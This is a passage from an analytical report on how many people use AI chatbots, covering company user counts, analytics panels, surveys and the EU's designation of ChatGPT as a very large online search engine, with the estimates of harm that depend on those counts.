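The omission matters most for an embedded assistant, one built into a product people already use. People generally open WhatsApp to message someone and may come across Meta AI while they are there, whereas people who go to ChatGPT's website generally want a chatbot. Suppose that of 100 people who use a messaging app in a month, 20 type a question to its assistant. Another 10 only tap a question the app suggests, 15 open the assistant by mistake and close it, and 25 only see a summary the app produced unasked. The company could report 20, 30, 45 or 70 monthly users, depending on which of these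 people it includes.

### Meta AI

Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across the company's apps, according to NBC DFW's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta AI has 1 billion monthly active users*. The assistant had launched 20 months earlier. McKay reports in *Meta AI Hits 1 Billion Users* that the count had doubled since September 2024.

Almost all of this was embedded use. Meta released a separate Meta AI app only on 29 April 2025, and Zuckerberg already claimed a billion users in the video introducing it, eNCA reports. iAfrica noted that he did not say how many people actively used the chatbot and how many only came across it in Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Engadget wrote in *Meta AI already has 1 billion active users* that readers might be among the billion "accidentally or otherwise".

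An assistant can have a billion monthly users even if only a small share of them use it on any one day. About 3.5 billion people a day were using at least one of Meta's apps in the autumn of 2025, according to Meta's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). If 1% of them opened the assistant each day, and they were different people every day, those 35 million daily users would add up to 1.05 billion over 30 days. In practice some people return, so reaching a billion a month would take more daily users than that, but the number could still be anywhere from tens of millions to several hundred million.

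A daily count would narrow this down, but Zuckerberg gave only its growth in his prepared remarks for Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). He said 60% more people were "interacting with the assistant each day" than before Meta rebuilt it. "Interacting" seems to exclude people who only saw the assistant, though it could still include people who tapped it by accident.

The monthly total is also getting old. The News in Data dates Meta's last figure to May 2025, but Zuckerberg repeated it that October, saying that more than a billion people used Meta AI monthly, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that a year later he told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a personal agent that Meta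 launched in August 2026. That figure counts registered users of a different product and doesn't show how many people use Meta AI inside WhatsApp, where Meta says most of the engagement happens.

### Gemini and AI Overviews

Google's count of Gemini users has grown more than tenfold in two years. The first two figures below come from court documents, according to 9to5Google (2025), and the rest come from Google's announcements.

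| Date | Google's count of monthly users | Sensor Tower's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | |
| March 2025 | 350 million | |
| May 2025 | more than 400 million | |
| October 2025 | more than 650 million | |
| November 2025 | | 346 million |
| Results for the end of 2025 | more than 750 million | |
| May 2026 | 900 million | 662 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million | |
| October 2026 | more than 1 billion | |

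Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported its latest figure for Gemini, one billion users, in results published on 28 October. The text of the release includes only "one billion users", but the accompanying slides specify that they are monthly, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Alphabet gave no daily count. In July, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that daily users had tripled in a year (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Monthly users grew only about 2.4-fold in the fourteen months before that, so a larger share of them must now use Gemini on a typical day.

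Google describes all these people as users of "the Gemini app". 9to5Google took this to mean the standalone app and website, not Gemini features in other Google products. But on many Android phones, holding down a button opens Gemini, and Google doesn't say in its results whether someone who does this by accident, or only to set a timer, counts as a user.

AI Overviews are harder to classify. Google's search engine generates these summaries automatically and shows them with the results, so people receive them without choosing to use a chatbot. A father who searches for the right dose of a children's painkiller may get an answer from a language model, and a wrong answer would misinform him just as one from Gemini would. Moomoo's *Alphabet Q3 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) puts the audience for AI Overviews at more than 2 billion. That page is an AI-generated summary of the call, so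 the figure deserves some caution. If it covers everyone who saw an overview, it includes people who scrolled past without reading it.

Google has since made it harder to separate people who are shown an AI answer from people who ask for one. Its search engine also offers AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. AI Mode had just over 100 million monthly users in July 2025, before Google expanded it worldwide, and more than 1 billion a year later. By then Google had merged it with AI Overviews into what Pichai called "one seamless Search experience". Someone who reads a summary and types a further question could now count as a user of either feature or both, and Pichai did not say how Google counts them.

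Whether to count these people depends on the harm being estimated. Leaving them out of an estimate of misinformation could exclude more people than use Gemini, but including them would add little to an estimate of emotional dependence, since few people become attached to search summaries.

### How Sensor Tower makes its estimates

Sensor Tower says it tracks what 5 million consumers around the world do on their devices, according to The Information. It scales the results up, much as Similarweb does with web traffic. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) uses a measure called True Audience, which counts unique users across an assistant's phone app and website. If 80 million people use the app, 50 million use the site and 30 million use both, the audience is 100 million. The firm therefore has to estimate the overlap as well as the two totals.

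Including website users raises the count far more for some assistants than for others. ChatGPT's app had about 1 billion monthly users in May 2026, and its combined audience was about 1.1 billion. Reuters (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had 56 million app users that spring. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) puts the figure at 245 million with the website included. An error in the web data could therefore change the estimate for Claude a great deal but would barely change the one for ChatGPT.

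With a panel this large, random sampling error is small. If the 5 million were a random sample of 5 billion internet users, the estimate of 662 million for Gemini would have a margin of error of about 1.5 million. But a large panel can be as unrepresentative as a small one, as with Similarweb's sample.

OpenAI's count offers a rough check on Sensor Tower's estimates. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 810 million *monthly* users in November 2025, a month after OpenAI announced 800 million *weekly* users. Both could be right only if nearly everyone who used ChatGPT in a month used it every week. More likely, Sensor Tower's estimate was too low, OpenAI's count of accounts and browsers was well above the number of people, or both.

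### The gap between 662 million and 900 million

Google's May 2026 figure for Gemini was 36% higher than Sensor Tower's. There are several possible reasons:

- Google may count accounts or devices, while Sensor Tower tries to count people. To explain the whole gap this way, every 100 people would have to appear in Google's records as 136 users.
- Google may include ways of reaching Gemini that the panel misses, such as the button on an Android phone.
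- The two may set different thresholds, for instance if Google counts everyone who opens the app and Sensor Tower ignores very short sessions.
- The panel may contain too few people from the countries or age groups where Gemini is most popular.

Timing doesn't explain the gap. Google announced its figure in May, so the figure must describe that month or an earlier one, when Gemini probably had fewer users.

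The gap was also much wider six months earlier, when Google's figure for October 2025 was almost twice Sensor Tower's for November. Sensor Tower's estimate then rose by 91% and Google's count by 38%. A fixed difference in definitions would have kept the ratio roughly constant, so something else must have changed. People may have moved from ways of using Gemini that the panel misses to ones it records. Sensor Tower may also have combined app and web use differently in November. None of this shows which number is more accurate.

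### Grok, Claude and the Chinese assistants

Grok is made by xAI, part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and many people use it inside the social network X. SpaceX's *S-1 Excerpts*, from the prospectus for its stock market listing, give about 117 million monthly users of "Grok's AI features" as of 31 March 2026. The same paragraph gives two larger figures that could be mistaken for Grok's audience: 550 million monthly users for Grok and X together, and 1.3 billion accounts active over a year.

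The News in Data notes that the filing doesn't explain how SpaceX counts the use of Grok inside X. Grok can reply to questions in public posts, so thousands of people may read an answer to one person's question. If only the person who asks counts as a user, then 117 million understates the number of people who see what Grok writes.

Anthropic had published no user count for Claude by 12 October 2026, according to The News in Data, so only outside estimates are available. Similarweb estimated that Claude's phone app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later, an average growth of about 27% a month. Sensor Tower's estimate for May was 56 million, which at that pace would have grown to about 115 million by August, well below Similarweb's 157 million. Either growth sped up over the summer or the two firms' estimates differ.

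The large Chinese assistants include DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Sensor Tower's announcement gives no user counts for them, but its market shares put a rough upper limit on how many of their users it could have counted. In May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion for each of the three. That leaves about 370 million for all other assistants combined, Chinese or not.

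This remainder is a poor guide to use within China. Google's app store does not operate on the mainland, where most Android users install apps from other stores, so a Western firm may have poor data on what they use. Even so, Sensor Tower estimated that DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Claude was not among the three despite its large combined audience, perhaps because so much of its use was on the web.

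### Ranking the counts and adding them up

| Assistant | Company figure | Period | What the company said counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion, late September 2026 | week | sending a message |
| Gemini | more than 1 billion, October 2026 | month | not stated with the figure |
| Meta AI | more than 1 billion, October 2025 | month | not stated with the figure |
| Grok | about 117 million, March 2026 | month | using "Grok's AI features" |

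ChatGPT fairly clearly has more users than Gemini. Its weekly count is higher than Gemini's monthly count, and Sensor Tower, using one method for both, also puts ChatGPT well ahead. Gemini and Meta AI can't be ranked against each other, because their figures are a year apart and either company might be counting accidental taps. Sensor Tower's comparison can't be used to rank them either, because it must leave out most embedded use. It leaves only 370 million users for other assistants, and Meta AI's count alone is a billion.

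The size of ChatGPT's lead also depends on the measure. Comscore, another analytics firm, estimated that ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants in June 2026, down from 70% in January, while Gemini's share rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel or a margin of error.

A chatbot's share can fall without anyone leaving it. If ten people use only ChatGPT, its share is 100%. If five of them start using Gemini as well, those five are counted twice, making 15 users in total, and ChatGPT's share drops to 67%. Something like this seems to be happening. Americans who used ChatGPT and then installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Reuters.

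For the same reason, adding the counts together doesn't give the number of different people. Sensor Tower's estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude add up to about 2 billion, but if everyone who used Gemini or Claude also used ChatGPT, the total would be only 1.1 billion people. If half of Gemini's users and four-fifths of Claude's also used ChatGPT, it would be at most 1.48 billion. For a harm that affected 1 in 10,000 people a month, using the sum would give about 200,000 cases a month instead of at most 148,000.

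Messages don't have this problem, because each one goes to a single assistant. Researchers could therefore add up faulty answers across all services if each company published how many answers its assistant gave and they measured each assistant's error rate.

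## Surveys and browsing panels in the United States

In a survey in late 2024, 28% of working-age Americans said they used ChatGPT. That October, only 4.6% of households visited it in an American browsing panel, whose members let a firm record their web visits. Both samples were large, so chance doesn't explain the sixfold difference.

The survey figure comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which used more than 10,000 responses to online surveys from August and November. A commercial survey firm recruited the respondents from its pool of volunteers, and the researchers weighted the answers to match official statistics. They first defined generative AI, giving ChatGPT as an example. The quarter of respondents who had never heard of it skipped the remaining questions, and the others said whether they used it and which products. The researchers also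 found that 19% had used ChatGPT in the previous week.

The panel figure comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which uses Comscore's records of roughly 170,000 to 240,000 active households a month. The share of households that visited ChatGPT rose from 4.6% in October 2024 to a peak near 7.9% within the next nine months.

| | Survey | Browsing panel |
|---|---|---|
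| Population | people aged 18 to 64 | households, each identified by one computer |
| Devices | any, at home or at work | desktop and laptop computers |
| Period | current use, or the past week | one calendar month |
| What counts | saying that you use ChatGPT | loading a ChatGPT page |

### How much each difference explains

The difference in period explains only part of the gap. Monthly use in the survey was between 19% and 28%, and even 19% is four times the panel figure.

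The two methods give closer results over a longer period. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, also used Comscore data and found that 16.3% of households had visited ChatGPT at least once by the end of 2024. A household is counted after one visit on its home computer, even if everyone in it later switches to a phone.

Use at work accounts for a few percentage points of the gap between surveys and browsing panels. Bick and colleagues found that 39.6% of respondents used some form of generative AI, and 33.7% used it outside work. About 15% of users therefore used it only at work, many of them probably on an employer's computer, which a household panel doesn't track. If the same share of ChatGPT users use it only at work, leaving them out lowers weekly use from 19% to about 16%.

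Age has a similar effect. In February 2024, the polling organisation Pew Research Center found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used ChatGPT, compared with 23% of all adults. If the same ratio applied here, including people over 64 would lower the 16% to about 14%.

The panel leaves out phones, but Comscore's own data suggest that phones mattered less in 2024 than they do now. Comscore's *AI Assistants Head into 2026 on a High Note* (2026) reports 54.3 million mobile visitors to the leading assistants in December 2025, up 107% in a year, and 83.0 million desktop visitors, up 18%. That implies about 26 million mobile and 70 million desktop visitors in December 2024. If nobody used both, adding phones would have raised the total by 37%, and the panel's 4.6% to 6.3%.

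Counting households instead of people could raise or lower the figure. If a couple share a laptop and only one of them uses ChatGPT, the panel records a household that uses it. If each has a laptop and Comscore tracks only one, it may miss the one used for ChatGPT.

After these adjustments, the survey still gives 14% in a week and the panel 6.3% in a month. Much of the remaining difference is probably because the panel records little of some households' browsing. Shi and colleagues found Google searches from only about 49% of active households in a given month. If the true share was 90%, the panel missed nearly half of the households that used Google, and a similar correction for ChatGPT would raise 4.6% to about 8.5%. That correction overlaps with the one for phones, because people also search Google on their phones.

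Comscore's published estimates, which are meant to describe the whole country, are much closer to the survey's. Its total of 70 million desktop visitors would be about a quarter of American adults, but it covers several assistants and may count someone with two computers twice.

Comscore's own figures also differ. For March 2026, it reported 33.86 million American desktop visitors to ChatGPT in one release, while its *Q1 2026 AI Intelligence Report* gives 87 million desktop visitors. The second figure is 2.6 times the first, though it may not cover only the United States. For Microsoft's Copilot the ratio is almost nine, so a single scaling factor can't explain the differences. Copilot is built into other Microsoft products, and one of the two counts may include more of that use.

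Pew has used both methods at almost the same time. In March 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) bought the browsing records of 900 adults who had agreed to let an app track them. According to EMARKETER's *Study reveals web users see AI everywhere online, but few understand it*, 13% visited an AI tool such as ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney that month. In Pew's survey from the start of the month, 34% of adults said they had ever used ChatGPT. The records covered only visits made in a web browser on a tracked device, so use of the ChatGPT app would not appear in them.

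The surveys are the better guide to how many Americans use ChatGPT. Panels are more useful for comparing what the same households do before and after they start using it, because people are unlikely to remember this accurately.

### Pew's surveys of adults and teenagers

About half of American adults now use chatbots, many of them only occasionally. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February 2026, and 49% said they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". Daily users made up 24% of all adults, including 4% who said they used chatbots almost constantly. Another 10% used them several times a week, and 15% less often.

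Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses and interviews some people by phone, so its sample doesn't depend on people who volunteer for online surveys. The margin of sampling error was 1.6 percentage points, which doesn't include error from people declining to take part. The overall response rate was 3% after accounting for people who refused to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for differences that Pew measures, such as age and how often people go online, but not for an unmeasured interest in AI.

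Pew's 2024 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable. In August 2024, 33% of adults said they had "ever used" a chatbot, a question Pew asked only of people who had heard of chatbots. In 2026, Pew asked everyone about current use. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could have said yes in 2024 and no in 2026, so the rise to 49% may understate the growth in use.

Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used them, and about three in ten did so daily. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers online between 25 September and 9 October 2025, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that more than half of the daily users talked to chatbots at least several times a day.

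Most of this use is ordinary. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (Jungco, 2026) reports that 12% had used them for emotional support, which is roughly one in five of the teenagers who use chatbots and about the same proportion as among adult users.

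These surveys fill a gap left by OpenAI's study of messages, which excluded known minors, but neither covers children under 13.

### Why people misreport their own use

Some people hide their use of AI. *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) notes that surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. To test whether embarrassment could explain this, the researchers asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. They asked about peers because a student who won't admit to using AI for an essay may still answer honestly about other students.

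The students' estimates of their peers' use were about 30 points higher than their reports of their own. The researchers suspect that students were ashamed to admit how much they used AI. But KQED points out that students may overestimate their peers' use, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. The 30-point gap therefore can't be used to correct other surveys, especially surveys of adults, who don't have teachers to worry about.

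Social pressure can also lead people to overstate their AI use. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast, the interviewer suggested that employees might exaggerate their use when their employer wants them to adopt AI, and Imas agreed that the context matters. There is no reliable way to remove the bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on the problem, warns that techniques for getting honest answers can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

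Respondents also misreport their use by accident. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe three weeks ago may forget it, or remember it as last week. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure. Only 49% said they used a chatbot, so at least 11% of adults use AI built into other products without counting themselves as chatbot users.

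The same problem may affect Meta AI. Only 14% of American adults said they used it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, even though Meta claims a billion monthly users worldwide. Living outside the United States could explain some of the mismatch, if most of Meta AI's users do. But people who tapped the assistant by accident, or never learned its name, would also say they didn't use it.

If survey errors come mainly from people hiding or forgetting their use, true use is higher than the survey estimates, and the gap between surveys and browsing panels is wider than it looks. Survey error could explain the whole gap only if a large share of the people who said they used ChatGPT were wrong or lying, and there is little evidence of that.

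### Who the users are

Surveys can collect details about chatbot users that companies may not learn from counting accounts. The adult figures below come from Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, and the daily figures are from Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*.

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily |
|---|---|---|
| 13–17 (autumn 2025) | 64% | about 30% |
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% |
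| 30–49 | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% |

Chatbot use varies with income almost as much as with age. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults with upper incomes used chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues found that about 40% of workers with a degree used generative AI at work, compared with about 20% of those without one. Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots in 2026, but more men used them every day.

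Blank and colleagues found that the gaps by age and income were widening up to the end of 2024. The age gap, at least, has since narrowed. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, the share of adults under 30 who used ChatGPT rose only from 58% to 61% between early 2025 and early 2026, while the share of people aged 65 and over who used it nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%.

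Uses of chatbots also vary by age. One in five adults under 30 has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with one in ten of all adults. More adults overall (20%) have asked a chatbot for medical advice, and people under 50 are more likely than older people to do so.

### Users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

American surveys provide little information about the low- and middle-income countries where OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing fastest. For *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in these four countries to share their full chat histories. A program on each person's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The researchers used language models to classify 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, and compared samples of the labels with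 human judgements.

Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. Roughly four-fifths of conversations were therefore unrelated to work, similar to the 73% of messages in OpenAI's worldwide data. Topics varied more between countries. Health and wellness stood out in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, current affairs in Nigeria, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan.

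The researchers also tracked conversations in which people mainly express themselves, for instance by describing a feeling, rather than ask for information or give the chatbot a task. The share of these conversations grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. It also rose within individual users' histories, so the arrival of more talkative users can't fully explain the increase.

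The sample is far from typical. Everyone in it did small paid jobs online, two-thirds were men, and the median age in Pakistan was 24. It leaves out people who use AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine. The study is good evidence that these kinds of use exist and are common among young, digitally skilled people, but it can't show what share of Nigerians ask ChatGPT about religion.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that tests that are mainly in English and tend to treat emotional support and practical tasks separately will miss the typical conversation in these countries. A woman in Lahore might describe her symptoms in Urdu, say she is frightened, and ask for a translation of her prescription, all in one conversation. An assistant that does well on each part in English could still fail her. But if she has no doctor to ask, her alternative to the assistant may be worse, so the excess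 harm could be small even if the assistant makes more mistakes in Urdu.

### The same total with different users

Pew's figures for ChatGPT give a rough idea of how much a change in the mix of users can alter the expected harm. If adults under 30 and those aged 65 and over each make up a fifth of American adults, the under-30 share of ChatGPT's adult users would have fallen from about 34% in early 2025 to 28% a year later. The share aged 65 and over would have risen from 6% to 9%.

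Now take two hypothetical harms, each affecting 1 in 10,000 users a year outside the group most at risk and 5 in 10,000 within it. Emotional dependence is more common among under-30s, and following bad advice about medicines is more common among people aged 65 and over. For every 100 million users, the change in ages alone would have these effects:

| Hypothetical harm | With the 2025 mix of ages | With the 2026 mix of ages |
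|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 23,600 people | 21,100 people |
| Following bad advice about medicines | 12,400 people | 13,500 people |

One harm falls by about 11% and the other rises by about 9%, even though the number of users and the assistant's behavior stay the same. The effect would be larger if the risk were more concentrated or the mix changed faster, as it could when an assistant becomes popular in schools or expands into a new country. Multiplying a single 2025 rate of harm by the 2026 user count would miss both changes.

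## The European Union's user threshold and ChatGPT

In the European Union, what an online service's owner must do to prevent harm can depend on how many people use the service. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates intermediary services, which carry, store or help people find content, mostly made by others. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms (such as social networks and marketplaces) and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT's search feature alone now has about four times that many.

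### What OpenAI has to count

Article 24(2) of the law, in the Council of the EU's text, requires providers of platforms and search engines to publish a user count at least every six months. The count is the average monthly number of "active recipients" in the EU over the previous six months.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) explains that an active recipient of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees the results. The person doesn't need to have an account or click on anything. Someone who uses both the website and the app should count once "where possible", but the law does not require companies to track individuals to ensure this. Companies may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking.

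OpenAI publishes this figure only for ChatGPT's search feature, which looks things up on the web before answering.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

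When a service is growing quickly, its six-month average lags behind its current number of users. For example, monthly counts of 15, 25, 35, 45, 58 and 70 million average 41.3 million, although a service with these counts would reach the threshold in the fourth month. Regulators can reduce this delay by asking for an updated figure, which they can do at any time.

The series also doesn't measure how fast ChatGPT as a whole grew in Europe. The average nearly tripled between the periods ending in March and September 2025, while OpenAI's worldwide weekly count probably about doubled between the midpoints of those periods. Some of the extra growth may have come from ChatGPT searching the web more often for existing users.

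*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's European users, though that slice may be large. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts. If every prompt had that chance, someone who sent ten prompts in a month would be 99.8% likely to trigger at least one search. Some users rarely ask anything that needs a search, but the feature could still reach most of ChatGPT's European users even if fewer than half of the answers they read used a search.

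OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes the figure as an average "calculated over a six-month period" and warns that it "should not be relied upon or used for other purposes" than complying with the law. The warning protects OpenAI, but it is also sensible advice for anyone estimating harm, because the figure excludes people whose conversations never involve a search.

### Ten months from count to designation

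OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure in October 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, began assessing whether the law applied (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*). In February, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March (Stieffatre, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, about ten months after OpenAI published a figure above the threshold.

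Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing already had that status. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives their declared audiences as 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing.

Classifying ChatGPT was harder than establishing that it had enough users. OpenAI's count would have had to be 2.7 times too high for the true number to fall below 45 million, so the size of the audience can't explain the delay. In its short public explanation, the Commission notes that ChatGPT can respond to prompts "including by searching the web" and concludes that it is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

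### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and returns results "in any format". Supporters of the designation rely heavily on the phrase "in any format", because a written paragraph is a format just as a list of links is.

They have several other arguments:

- The EU's AI Act, a separate law on AI systems, refers in its preamble to chatbots that search websites and combine what they find into a single answer. Lorente and Gardhouse take this as evidence that lawmakers wanted the idea of a search engine to keep up with technology.
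- Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries above their links. If composing an answer disqualified a service, part of Google Search would be in doubt too.
- OpenAI's own transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, who have argued for this classification since 2023.

Websites can opt out of ChatGPT's search results, but this is a weak argument against the designation because Google's index is also incomplete. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that Google's index covers about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

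The main objection is that the DSA covers only intermediaries. Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that an intermediary should be neutral towards other people's content, whereas a chatbot generates most of its output itself. He accepts that the phrase "in any format" supports including chatbots, but notes that lawmakers settled these categories in 2022, before chatbots became an important source of information. Joan Barata, of the Católica University in Porto, told Jahangir that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He would separate tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even when the answers start from a search.

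The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Lorente and Gardhouse think it is partly one, because paying users can build custom versions of the chatbot and share them publicly. But platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its output is someone else's material, which could have given OpenAI a defence when that output is harmful.

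For answers based on a live web search, the supporters have the stronger case, since the definition describes what the feature does. Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT works like a search engine when it answers from its training alone, because the model has in effect stored much of the web. That is harder to accept, because the definition requires a search of websites and a model answering from its training doesn't perform one.

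This leaves it unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Coverage could even change within a single chat. A mother might ask about a fever medicine and get an answer from the web, then ask whether she can double the dose and get an answer from the model's training. The second answer might not be covered, even though it could do more harm.

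Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way around this. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and any "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. MLex reports that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two. The courts may also have to decide; Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations.

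### Duties, deadline and penalties

Designation adds these main duties to the general rules that already applied:

- **Risk assessment.** OpenAI must assess risks every year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and users' physical and mental well-being.
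- **Mitigation.** It must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, for instance by changing the product's design.
- **Audits.** An independent auditor must check every year whether the company complies.
- **Data.** Regulators can demand data, and approved researchers can request it to study these risks. Other qualifying researchers can use whatever is already public.
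- **Advertising.** OpenAI must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows.

Access to data could make the biggest difference to estimates of harm, because outsiders have almost no way to measure how often ChatGPT harms its users. Public data will help less than it does with social networks, because most chats are private. Approved access can also be slow or hard to get. PPC Land reports that the German regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that researchers withdrew six.

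News reports give different dates for the deadline. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the companies four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land's date, the end of December, is consistent with that. But Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, gives the end of November, only three months after the designation. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026), a summary from the same morning, also gives the November date, so an early version of the announcement may have contained a mistake. This report uses the Commission's date, which means the extra duties will begin to apply more than a year after OpenAI reported 120.4 million users.

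Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. With revenue of about $50 billion a year, OpenAI could face a fine of up to $3 billion. So far, fines have been much smaller and have come slowly. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. At the same pace, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028.

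### The case for a threshold based on users

The DSA's preamble justifies the threshold by arguing that once a service reaches a significant share of the population, its risks "may have a disproportionate impact". Starting with the number of users is reasonable because regulators can learn it before anyone knows the rate of harm. Companies above the threshold then have to investigate that rate. The preamble says they should consider how severe and probable each harm is, how many people it could affect and whether it can be reversed.

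Cost is another reason to exempt smaller services. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), which argued for designating ChatGPT, cites estimates that complying costs one large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. At the higher figure, a service with 45 million users would pay about €6 per user. A service with one million users would probably have less work to do, but even a tenth of that cost would be €26 per user, which might put the service out of business.

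The threshold is a weak guide to harm because a small service can do more harm than a large one. Suppose a general assistant has 50 million monthly users in the EU and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them each month, while a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, has 5 million and seriously harms 1 in 1,000. The assistant would harm 500 people a month and the companion chatbot 5,000, but only the assistant would have enough users to face the heaviest duties.

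The DSA's general rules apply to platforms of any size (Peers, 2026), but a companion chatbot may not be a platform or a search engine. In *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) place chatbots such as Character.AI in a "regulatory grey zone". A chatbot that never searches the web and doesn't let users publish anything might stay outside the DSA even with 100 million users. Lowering the user threshold would not change that, because the threshold applies only to services that already count as platforms or search engines.

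An assistant embedded in another product can come under the DSA's heaviest duties however few people use it. The Commission told Jahangir that a language model could fall under the law if it is part of a designated service. X's designation allowed the Commission to investigate Grok, and AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is using the law's data access rules to study Google's AI Overviews. But the published count covers the whole service, so Google's 364 million doesn't show how many people read an AI summary. A designation can also cover only part of a service. The Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, its public broadcasting feature, so private chats with Meta AI may fall outside the designation, as Snapchat's messages do.

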